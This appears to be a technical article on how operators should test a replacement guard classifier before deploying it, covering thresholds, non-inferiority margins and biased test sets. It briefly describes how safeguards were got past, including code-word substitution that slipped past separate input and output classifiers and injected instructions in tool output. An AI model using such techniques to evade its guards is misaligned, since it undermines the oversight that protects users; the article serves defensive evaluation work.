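# Acceptance testing for replacing a guard model in production

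## What a guard model does and what a replacement can change

A guard model (or guard) is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system and blocks or escalates what it classifies as harmful. Developers also train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and a guard is a separate check that can still stop those attempts. Operators replace their guards from time to time, perhaps because a cheaper one has come out or because the current one blocks too many harmless requests. In acceptance testing, an operator checks whether the new guard is good enough before making the switch. This is harder than testing most software because harmful requests are rare, the operator usually never sees the ones a guard misses, and a guard that has become worse at its job keeps running normally.

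### Where the guard sits

An input guard screens the user's request before the protected model, the AI model that writes the answers, responds to it. An output guard screens the answer. A service can do both. For example, OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns separate sets of scores for the request and the answer. When an application shows the answer as the model writes it, the scores come only once the answer is complete. The input can also include more than what the user typed. On Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, the guards also cover files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

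Screening inputs and outputs separately can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless without the request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one guard for inputs and another for outputs, and testers got past them by having the protected model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The guard in Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* screens the request and answer together, so it is more likely to catch the substitution.

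A cascade saves computing time by using a guard that needs little computation to screen everything and pass only suspicious items to a guard that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade whose first stage is a probe, a small classifier that works on the protected model's internal activations. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what a slow reasoning guard should assess, and sometimes runs that guard in the background so that users do not have to wait (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second stage clears them, but harmful items that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful items and the second catches 95% of what it receives, the cascade as a whole catches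 about 90%. Replacing only the first stage can therefore lower the catch rate of the whole system.

### From a score to a block

Most guards produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag an item when the score is above a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses one threshold for a single guard and two for a cascade. The cascade lets an item through if its score is at or below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a large language model for a decision. Raising a single threshold reduces flags and false alarms, while misses stay the same or increase.

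The score looks like a probability, but it is poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that they tended to be overconfident. Even the best-calibrated guard had an average gap of more than 10 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. A score of 0.9 from one guard may therefore not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

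The choice of threshold determines the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on a validation set. Because attacks are so rare, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the guard would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chat logs. This second method fixes the flag rate on those logs in advance, and the share of attacks caught depends on the resulting threshold.

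Policy determines what happens after a flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals rather than automatic blocks, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guard for Russian and English, likewise treats the verdict as one input to a moderation policy. A flagged request on Fable 5 usually goes to a less capable model. When counting errors, it is simplest to treat every flag as a block.

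### The four outcomes

Take an invented chat service that handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 20,000 is harmful. That makes 500 harmful requests a day. The old guard, meaning the one now in production, catches 90% of them and flags 0.10% of all traffic. Each request then has one of four outcomes:

| Requests per day | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
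| Harmful | 450 (caught) | 50 (misses) | 500 |
| Harmless | 9,550 (false alarms) | 9,989,950 (correctly passed) | 9,999,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that the guard lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items let through, here 50 in 500, or 10%. The catch rate, which research papers usually call recall or sensitivity, is the share stopped, here the other 90%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the guard flags, rightly or wrongly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 450 in 10,000, or 4.5%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 0.005%.

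A precision of 4.5% sounds like a broken guard, but it follows mostly from the prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the formula, which in these terms is

precision = (π × c) / (π × c + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the prevalence, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless items that the guard flags. The old guard flags fewer than one harmless request in a thousand (f = 0.0955%), yet there are so many harmless requests that their false alarms outnumber the catches by 21 to 1. A worked example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) isolates the effect. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1 interaction in 100 is an attack. Put the same defence where 1 in 1,000 is an attack, and its precision is 8.3%. A precision figure from a test set that is half harmful says almost nothing about precision on live traffic.

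Accuracy, the share of all items that the guard gets right, is an even worse measure. The old guard's accuracy is 99.904%. Switching it off would raise accuracy to 99.995%, because all but 500 of the 10 million requests should be let through.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared classifiers that wrote out their reasoning before deciding with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless items, one safety classifier caught only 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it. Even 1% is loose for the invented service, where it would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day.

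### What a replacement can break

A replacement guard may differ from the old one in its weights, size, threshold or rules. Another possible change is to keep the same guard but change the model behind it.

The most common change is new weights, and a newer version is not necessarily a better guard. *RealGuard* (2026) measured Meta's Llama Guard 4 at an F1 score of 65.5 on requests, against 68.8 for Llama Guard 3. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate.) The in-house results in the model description that NVIDIA hosts are more favorable to the newer version, but not on every measure. Its catch rate on model answers was 4 points higher than its predecessor's in English but 2 points lower on multilingual text. F1 on the multilingual text was unchanged because a drop in false alarms offset the extra misses. A service with many users outside the English-speaking world could therefore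 lose protection through this upgrade while the F1 score stayed the same.

A cheaper model can do nearly as well on easy material and fail badly on other material. Kramár and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash Lite the same instructions for spotting cyberattack requests. On short attack prompts, Flash Lite missed 11% and Flash missed 9%, a difference many operators would accept for the saving. When the researchers hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of code, Flash Lite missed 55% and Flash missed 6%. On harmless prompts of similar length, Flash Lite raised fewer false alarms (0.2% against 0.7%), so an operator who judged by complaints from people with long prompts would have preferred it.

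Changing the threshold changes how a guard behaves even though its weights stay the same, and the size of the effect depends on the model. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards on South-East Asian languages and cultures, found that 0.5 is the usual threshold, but that two fine-tuned guards had their best F1 near 0.1 and that their F1 fell quickly as the threshold rose. For the guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a search for the best single threshold changed the average score by less than 0.001. Keeping the old guard's threshold for a new guard therefore has unknown effects, even though it looks like changing nothing. An operator can also end up with an old threshold on a new model without doing anything. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

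Retraining can shift the balance between misses and false alarms in much the same way. Anthropic deliberately has its guards block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the guards on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new guard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new guard also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

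A changed harm policy also alters what counts as an error. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology guard to spell out which uses are benign, retrained the guard on them, and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of that drop was intended, but an overly broad exemption would also have reduced diversions, and the total does not show whether any of the drop came from that. Test examples labelled under the old rules are of limited help, since some of their labels are now wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy along with each item, so editing that policy is enough to change what the guard blocks, without any retraining.

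In the last case, the guard stays the same but the model it protects changes. Liu and colleagues had guards classify answers that ten different models had given to attack prompts. The F1 of the original Llama Guard ranged from 44 on answers from Llama 2 to 75 on answers from Koala. Some of that spread may come from the mix of harmful and harmless answers, which affects F1 and differed between models. Liu and colleagues also suspect that guards trained on one model's answers do less well on answers in another model's style. A probe depends even more on the protected model because it works on that model's activations, so a new protected model needs a new probe.

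### Why a worse guard produces no error message

A complete guard outage is noticeable, at least in principle. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* distinguishes services that fail open, letting all traffic through during an outage, from those that fail closed, letting none through. In the first case flags drop to zero, and in the second the whole service stops. A fall in the guard's catch rate from 90% to 70% is harder to notice, because the guard still answers every call on time and in the right format. Standard monitoring tracks error rates, response times and availability, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these measure whether a response came, not whether it was any good. Of the verifiable public AI incidents that the paper examined, 53% were silent, meaning that these metrics did not reveal them.

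Users do not fill the gap, because their reports mostly reveal wrong blocks. Someone whose harmless request sets off a guard on Fable 5 gets a notice and can send feedback, and Anthropic uses reports of wrong blocks to narrow the guards. Someone whose harmful request gets through has no reason to report it. People do sometimes report misses, as the Amazon researchers did, but these reports arrive by chance and can't be used to work out a miss rate. Searching for misses by reading unflagged requests at random is also impractical. In the invented service, the 50 daily misses are among 9,990,000 unflagged requests, so a reviewer would read about 200,000 requests for each miss found.

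A guard model's false alarms and misses need not rise and fall together. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports how several configurations of one guardrail handled 2,000 test turns, about half of which it should have blocked. Three configurations raised nearly the same number of false alarms (37, 37 and 36) but had 249, 99 and 47 misses, respectively.

Now suppose somebody offers the invented service a new guard. It is cheaper to run, it flags 0.06% of traffic where the old guard flags 0.10%, and its developers describe it as at least as good. The flag rate is easy to confirm. The catch rate is not, and the table compares what would follow if it were 90%, as they imply, or 70%:

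| Per day | Old guard | New guard, if it catches 90% | New guard, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| False alarms | 9,550 | 5,550 | 5,650 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy | 99.904% | 99.944% | 99.942% |
| Misses | 50 | 50 | 150 |

With either catch rate, the service saves money, blocks about 4,000 fewer harmless requests a day, and has higher precision and accuracy. In the worse case, an operator who had people label every flag would see catches fall from 450 a day to 350. But the same fall would occur if fewer harmful requests came in, and the operator does not know how many did.

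## Deciding in advance what the new guard must show

An operator cannot measure a guard's catch rate from live traffic, so they have to run both guards on examples known to be harmful. They should decide what result would justify the switch before running the test, because afterward it is easy to find a standard that the cheaper new guard happens to meet.

### Three possible criteria

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. For a guard swap, the null hypothesis should be that the new guard is not good enough, so weak evidence leaves the old guard in place. The table gives three versions of this hypothesis. In it, c(old) and c(new) are the catch rates of the two guards, m(new) is the new guard's miss rate, L is a ceiling, and δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss in catch rate the operator would accept.

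| Criterion | Null hypothesis | What the test must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the miss rate | m(new) ≥ L | m(new) < L |
| Non-inferiority | c(old) − c(new) ≥ δ | c(old) − c(new) < δ |
| Superiority | c(new) ≤ c(old) | c(new) > c(old) |

A ceiling on the miss rate directly limits how much harm gets through, and it works even without an old guard to compare with. In the invented service, a ceiling of 12% allows at most 60 misses a day. But harder test examples raise any guard's miss rate, so the result applies to live traffic only if the examples resemble it. A ceiling can also allow a new guard that is much worse than the old one. If the old guard missed 5%, a new one that missed 11% would still pass.

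A non-inferiority test suits the common case in which the new guard is cheaper or raises fewer false alarms, and the operator would accept a small loss in return. Both guards are tested on the same examples, so unusually hard ones lower both scores. But the old guard may be a poor standard. French law similarly requires a new or modified tram or metro system to be at least as safe overall as what already exists. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the guide to this rule from the responsible state agency, STRMTG, adds that matching a system with unsatisfactory safety is not enough to put a new one into operation.

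Superiority is the natural choice when the operator is replacing the old guard because it misses too much. If the aim is to save money, a superiority test is wrong because a cheaper guard that is exactly as good as the old one would almost always fail it.

An operator can also combine criteria. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, count an update to a medical classifier as acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. For a guard, that could mean fewer false alarms than the old guard and a catch rate that is no lower than the old guard's by more than the margin.

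The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the non-inferiority criterion using a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. According to its guidance for drug trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the upper end of the interval for the loss must lie below the margin. The FDA normally uses a two-sided 95% interval, which gives a drug whose true loss equals the margin a 2.5% chance of passing. The invented service will use a one-sided 95% bound, which raises that chance to 5%.

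### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Many comparisons start from a different null hypothesis, that the two guards are equally good. If the data do not reject it, the tester reports "no significant difference". This puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the new guard, and a smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference.

Suppose the invented service tests each guard on a separate set of 20 harmful examples. The old guard catches 18 (90%) and the new one catches 14 (70%). The 95% interval for the drop in catch rate runs from about −4 points (a small gain) to 44 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but a 44-point drop would mean 220 more misses a day. With 100 examples for each guard and catches of 90 and 84, the difference is still not significant, and the interval still extends to a drop of 15 points, or about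 75 more misses a day.

Two hypothetical trials in the FDA's guidance show that testing for non-inferiority is different from testing for a significant difference. In one, the estimated difference between the drugs is zero, but the confidence interval is so wide that the new drug fails. In the other, the new drug is clearly worse than the old one but still passes, because the whole interval lies between zero and the margin. A "non-inferior" drug may therefore be worse than the old one, but by less than the agreed margin.

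A test can also miss a real loss because its examples do not separate good guards from bad ones. If half of the examples are so blatant that both guards catch all of them, a loss of 3 points on the other half becomes 1.5 points overall, which is within a 2-point margin. Harmless items labelled as harmful have a similar effect when both guards rightly let them through. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) discusses this problem in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). An insensitive test makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, but not a false finding of superiority.

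Mixing up the two guards' verdicts during the test also makes the guards look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients in a clinical trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A guard test would have a similar problem if a cache returned some of the old guard's verdicts under the new guard's name.

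Drug researchers can check a trial's sensitivity by including a placebo group, but this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. An operator working with stored examples can do a similar check without this problem by running a third guard known to be weak, perhaps one retired years ago, on the same examples. If the results do not clearly separate the weak guard from the guard being replaced, a finding that the new guard is non-inferior means little.

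### From tolerable harm to a margin

The margin follows from the number of extra misses that the operator would accept:

δ = extra misses accepted per day / harmful requests per day

If the operator of the invented service would accept 10 more misses a day, the margin is 10/500, or 2 percentage points. Misses would then rise by a fifth, from 50 to 60 a day, which adds 3,650 a year. People who understand the harm those misses would cause should decide whether the savings justify it.

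The operator has only an estimate of how many harmful requests arrive. If the estimate were 500 a day but the true number were 1,000, a 2-point margin would allow 20 more misses a day instead of 10. Calculating the margin from the highest plausible number is safer.

The same margin also allows a larger proportional increase in misses when the old guard is better. A drop in the detection rate from 90% to 88% raises misses by a fifth, but a drop from 99% to 97% triples them. Medical trials have this problem too. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. Where researchers expected the standard treatment to succeed in more than 80% of patients, no margin was larger than 20 percentage points, but most were wide enough to let the odds of success fall by half or more.

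Drug regulators often derive margins from the benefit of the existing treatment. The FDA estimates that benefit compared with placebo, then decides how much of it a new drug may lose. Reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, was compared with streptokinase, which had lowered mortality by an estimated 2.6 percentage points in earlier trials. To be cautious, the FDA used the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points. It decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this, so the margin was 1.05 points.

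Copying the "keep half" rule would be a mistake for guards. The old guard's benefit over having no guard is its full 90% catch rate, so a new guard could catch only 45% of harmful requests, let through 275 a day, and still pass. The EMA warns against this kind of reasoning because a treatment's large effect does not make a large loss acceptable.

Narrower margins require more test examples, so an operator with too few might choose a wider margin to fit them. The EMA's draft calls this bad practice and recommends admitting that the trial is too small to show what it should.

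The regulators differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows this if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, for example in safety. The EMA does not accept assumed advantages when the trial is being planned, but considers them afterwards in the overall decision. The EMA's approach seems better for guards, because a lower price is the reason for considering the swap but does not make a missed request less harmful.

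### A separate limit for each kind of harm

An overall catch rate treats every harmful request alike. Suppose 50 of the service's 500 daily harmful requests are grave, such as requests for help with building a weapon, and 450 are milder, such as insults aimed at a classmate. The old guard catches 90% of each. A new guard catches 94% of the mild ones but only 60% of the grave ones:

| Caught per day | Old guard | New guard |
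|---|---|---|
| Grave (50) | 45 | 30 |
| Mild (450) | 405 | 423 |
| All (500) | 450 | 453 |

Suppose 50 grave and 450 mild cases arrive each day, and a new guard raises the overall catch rate from 90% to 90.6% but misses 20 grave cases a day instead of 5. The operator can prevent this by requiring the new guard to pass in each category separately. Allowing the catch rate to fall by up to 2 percentage points in each category would permit 1 more grave miss and 9 more mild ones a day. If even one more grave miss a day is too many, that category needs a smaller margin or a superiority test, which requires the new guard to do better than the old one.

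The French railway guide has the same kind of restriction. It distinguishes collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, from individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian, and does not allow gains on individual risks to make up for shortcomings on collective ones. STRMTG also excludes any safety gained because people switch from cars to the new line, since counting it would lower the standard for the line itself. By the same logic, the new guard should get no credit for any improvement in the protected model's own refusal of harmful requests.

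Requiring the new guard to meet a separate limit in every category makes a good guard more likely to fail, though it doesn't make a bad one more likely to pass. If a good guard has a 90% chance of passing in each of five categories, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time. A few broad categories that reflect real differences in severity are therefore better than dozens of narrow ones.

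### Comparing guards at the same flag rate

A guard's catch rate depends on its threshold, so comparing two guards' catch rates gives little evidence of which is better unless both flag about the same share of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues set each guard to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. They then measured how often attacks got past each guard, using about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not used to train the guards. At this refusal rate, a probe did better than a very small language model and almost as well as a larger one. Without a shared refusal rate, the probe could have done as well simply by refusing more requests.

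Matching on flag rate is convenient because it needs no labels. Almost every flag in the invented service is a false alarm, so two guards with equal flag rates have nearly equal false-alarm rates. This does not hold for a test set that is half harmful, where a guard might flag more items only because it catches more of the harmful ones.

Guards set to the same refusal rate on public logs may refuse at different rates on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set an older system and its successor to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but in production the older one refused 0.073% of traffic and the newer one 0.038%. This mismatch does not undermine the finding that the newer system was more robust, since it had fewer serious vulnerabilities despite refusing less. If it had refused more, that might have explained the improvement. An operator should therefore match the guards on a recent sample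 of their own traffic if they can.

The sample of logged requests has to be large. If the operator sets the threshold so that 10 out of 10,000 requests exceed it, the true flag rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.17%. For the invented service, that is between 5,000 and 17,000 flags a day. With a million requests, the range narrows to between 0.094% and 0.106%.

The operator should then freeze the threshold before running the guard on the harmful test examples. Trying several thresholds on those examples and keeping the best makes the guard look better than it is, because the best threshold partly fits chance features of those examples. The same applies to any other setting. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of guards, they chose each guard's weight by minimising successful attacks on the test set itself. This probably made little difference for their best pair, since equal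 weights did almost as well, but an acceptance test should not use settings tuned on its own examples.

Comparing the guards at matched thresholds shows which is better, but the acceptance criterion has to apply to the threshold the new guard will use. The new guard offered to the invented service flags 0.06% of traffic. It might match the old guard's catch rate when both flag 0.10%, but its catch rate could still be 5 points lower at 0.06%. Feng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a classifier has a better overall trade-off between catches and false alarms but is still unacceptable because it does too much worse on one of them at its chosen threshold. Running the old guard at 0.06% as well would show whether a loss comes from the new guard or from the lower flag rate.

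### How small permitted losses add up

A margin permits a small loss at each swap, and these losses can add up if each new guard becomes the standard for the next. Five successive swaps that each lose 2 points take the catch rate from 90% to 80% and double the misses from 50 to 100 a day. Medical statisticians use the term biocreep for the same problem in drug trials, where a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next trial and the standard of care declines over time.

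A guard that is 2 points worse than the one it replaces should pass only 5% of the time, so five such replacements in a row are unlikely. Guards with smaller losses pass more easily. If the tests are large enough, a guard that is 1 point worse will usually pass, and ten of those replacements lose the same 10 points in total as five that are each 2 points worse.

Gladstone and Vach used simulations to estimate how often real trials would accept a worse treatment. They assumed that 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard one. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed would have been worse. That figure depends on the 69% assumption, and nobody knows what share of candidate guards are worse than the guards they would replace. The share could well be high when operators choose candidates mainly for their price.

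One remedy is to keep a fixed reference guard and compare every candidate with it, so that all the swaps together can lose only about 2 points. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine drugs, likewise recommends basing margins partly on the reference drug's original trials against placebo. A guard operator can go further and rerun the reference guard on current attacks. This is not always possible, because a provider may withdraw a hosted guard, and a probe works only with one protected model.

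A fixed reference becomes too lenient when guards improve. If the catch rate has risen from 90% to 96%, a comparison with the original guard would still allow it to fall to 88%. In simulations with a 5-point margin, Feng and colleagues found that comparing each new classifier only with the last approved one allowed a series of slightly worse versions to reduce both the catch rate and the share of harmless cases correctly passed. They also found that comparing with the first version did little better than approving everything when quality rose and fell over time. They solved both problems by comparing each candidate with all previously approved versions. An operator who tracks a single catch rate can get much the same protection by comparing each candidate with the best guard so far.

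An absolute floor also stops the drift, and it does not require keeping an old guard running. *Railway applications* (2001) describes methods that derive tolerable hazard rates from the performance of existing systems. The invented service could similarly subtract the permitted 2 points from the old guard's 90% catch rate and require all later guards to catch at least 88% of attacks, or miss at most 12%. If attacks become harder to catch, even the old guard may fall below the floor. If the new guard does too, the operator may still prefer it as the better of the two, but should not describe it as having met the standard.

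### Fixing the criterion before the test

Before anyone runs the new guard on the test examples, the operator should write down the criterion. For the invented service, it could read as follows:

- The new guard runs at the threshold that makes it flag 0.06% of a recent sample of ordinary traffic.
- In both the grave and the mild category, the upper 95% bound on its loss in catch rate against the reference guard is below 2 points.
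- The upper 95% bound on its overall miss rate is below 12%.

The EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence the choice. It also says that switching from superiority to non-inferiority after a trial has started is rarely acceptable. The equivalent in guard testing would be a team that set out to show that a new guard was better, failed, and then announced that the guard was "at least comparable".

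Repeated attempts also weaken the criterion. If an operator tests ten guards that are all exactly at the limit, and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The operator should therefore record every candidate tested, including failures, and test the winner again on fresh examples.

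## Building the set of test examples

A guard's catch rate depends on the harmful examples the operator tests it with. Those examples can come from confirmed production cases, red-team transcripts (records of people trying to get past a guard), experts, a language model or public benchmarks. Each source contains too much of some kinds of harm and too little of others, and some sources favour one of the two guards.

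### Production cases and the old guard's flags

Confirmed production cases are the most realistic examples, because real users wrote them. But the operator usually knows about them because the old guard flagged them. A set built only from those cases contains nothing the old guard missed, so the old guard scores 100% on it regardless of its true catch rate.

Suppose the invented service tests a new guard that also catches 90% of harmful requests, but misses partly different ones:

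| Harmful requests per day | Total | Old guard catches | New guard catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the old guard | 450 | 450 | 414 |
| Missed by the old guard | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| All | 500 | 450 | 450 |

The two guards are equally good, but on the 450 requests the old guard flagged, the new one scores 92% and the old one 100%, so the new one fails a test that allows a 2-point drop. A guard trained to copy the old one's verdicts would do much better on this set. It might catch 445 of the 450 flagged requests and none of the other 50, for a score of 98.9%, even though its true catch rate is 89%.

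Cases that reached the operator in other ways can have the opposite bias. If outsiders report harmful requests that got through, the old guard scores 0% on them, so almost any new guard looks like an improvement. Red-team transcripts have the same effect if the testers attacked the old guard and the operator kept only the successful attempts.

The operator therefore needs some examples that the old guard missed. A reviewer reading unflagged requests at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one miss. If half of the 50 daily misses are among the 1% of unflagged requests with the highest scores, a reviewer sampling only from that 1% would read about 4,000 per miss. Misses with very low scores would still be rare in such a sample. Once investigators confirm that someone was seeking harmful material, they can also look for misses among that person's other requests, but this leaves out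 people who have never been caught.

### Red-team, expert, synthetic and public examples

Red-team transcripts contain skilled and persistent attacks, which are rare in production logs, but they often cover few subjects. In the red-teaming that Cunningham and colleagues describe, testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Transcripts from such a programme contain many techniques but little about fraud or harassment.

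Testers also adapt their attacks to the guard they are testing, so a new guard may stop attacks designed for a different guard and still fail against attacks designed for it. When Anthropic tested cheaper classifiers, some of its test prompts came from outside red-teamers who had been attacking other classifiers. Anthropic advised having people attack the new classifiers directly before relying on the results.

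Experts can write examples of grave harms that have never appeared in the logs, but they are slow and expensive. Their examples also tend to state the harmful purpose clearly in a single well-formed request. Real users may leave the purpose out, misspell the key word or spread the request over several messages.

Language models can write as many synthetic examples as an operator needs. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents and had models with weak safety training write requests that broke each rule. An operator could do the same with their own policy to cover rules that nobody has yet been caught breaking. But the examples share the generating model's style. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* trained guards on synthetic data generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. More examples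 from the same generator would be an easy test for those guards because they would resemble the training data.

Public benchmarks take little work to obtain and allow comparison with published results, but the way they were assembled can make them easier than real traffic. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its harmful prompts from a collection that applies ten attack strategies to each prompt, and its harmless prompts from WildChat, keeping only those already labelled safe. A guard could do well on this mixture by flagging anything that reads like an attack template. Filtering by label may also have removed many of the harmless prompts that look dangerous, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

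Since every source has some bias, the operator should use several and report the catch rate for each separately. If the new guard does well on synthetic examples and badly on production cases, a pooled figure would hide the difference.

### How much results vary between test sets

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 as a check on AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or payment systems. The guard flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set of 60 tool calls, with 9% false alarms. The paper also tested it on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The guard flagged only 54% of the attackers' instructions, with 10% false alarms. Because the AgentDojo test included only 35 attack instructions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%, which is still well below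 85%.

Ray attributes the drop to the guard's categories, which describe harmful content and only partly cover the misuse of an agent's tools. Missing context may also have contributed, because the AgentDojo examples contained only the instructions, without the documents or tool results in which an agent would find them. An instruction such as "Forward this file to the following address" is harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a web page.

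Another of Ray's experiments shows how much context can matter. It used 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the untrusted version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored both versions the same in the other 108. Without the context, neither model could have told the versions apart, so the difference between the models would have disappeared. Test examples should therefore include everything the guard will see in production.

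The choice of test set can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI compared its guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b with its general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking on two public test sets. The guard model's F1 was 3.1 points higher on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set but 1.7 points lower on ToxicChat.

### Groups hidden in an average

An average over a varied test set can rise while protection against some kinds of harm collapses. Kang and colleagues measured the catch rates of 19 guards in 12 areas. The table gives some of their results for two generations of Llama Guard, along with the mean of all 12 areas:

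| Area | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| Law | 49.2% | 65.8% |
| Code generation | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| EU AI Act | 38.7% | 3.8% |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 24.5% | 3.4% |
| Mean of all 12 areas | 37.1% | 40.5% |

The newer guard did better on average and in ten areas, but it caught almost nothing in the two areas based on EU law. The guards ran at their own settings rather than at matched false-alarm rates, but F1, which also accounts for false alarms, fell just as sharply in those two areas.

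The average also depends on how many examples of each kind the set contains. An operator may include equal numbers of grave and mild examples because grave ones are too rare in real traffic to test otherwise. On such a set, the guard from the earlier example, which catches 94% of mild requests but only 60% of grave ones, would score 77% instead of the 90.6% it reaches on the invented service's traffic. To estimate the overall rate on live traffic, the operator has to weight each category by its share of real harmful requests:

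overall catch rate = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + …

where w is a category's share of harmful traffic and c is the catch rate in that category.

Catch rates can also differ widely between groups of people affected by a harm. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse with a model card, a document describing how the model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report the classifier's results by race in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often.

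A gap this large may barely affect the overall catch rate. If one test image in ten belonged to the badly served group and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, the overall rate would be 84.4%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier finds roughly as many abusive images as its existing tool, but the new classifier could still catch fewer images in one group and more in another.

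Rodriguez and colleagues caution that children are less protected only if the test set represents real cases. The images came from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, all of which somebody had detected. They also note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the tags may not identify what makes an image hard for the classifier. These limitations are reasons to investigate the gap further, and other developers' classifiers could have similar unpublished gaps.

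An operator should choose the groups before the test, as with categories of harm. Depending on the service, the groups might be based on the user's language, the target of the abuse, or the type of input. Text screened for hate is usually easier to sort by the group it targets than by its author's race, which the operator may not know and may have no right to infer.

### Harmless examples that look harmful

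A sample of ordinary traffic shows how many false alarms a guard will raise overall, but it contains few of the harmless requests that are hardest to classify, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses or a novelist's description of a bomb. A guard that always blocks these requests will make the service useless to the people who send them.

Cunningham and colleagues compared guards set to the same refusal rate on ordinary chat logs. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a difference that did not show up in the refusal rates on ordinary traffic.

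An operator can build hard harmless examples by changing harmful ones as little as possible. Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite each harmful request so that it kept the topic but complied with the rule. OpenAI trained its 2024 moderation model using templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful when the subject is a demographic group and harmless when it is an object, such as a black blanket. An operator can use similar pairs for testing. If a guard flags both versions, it is probably reacting to a word rather than the meaning.

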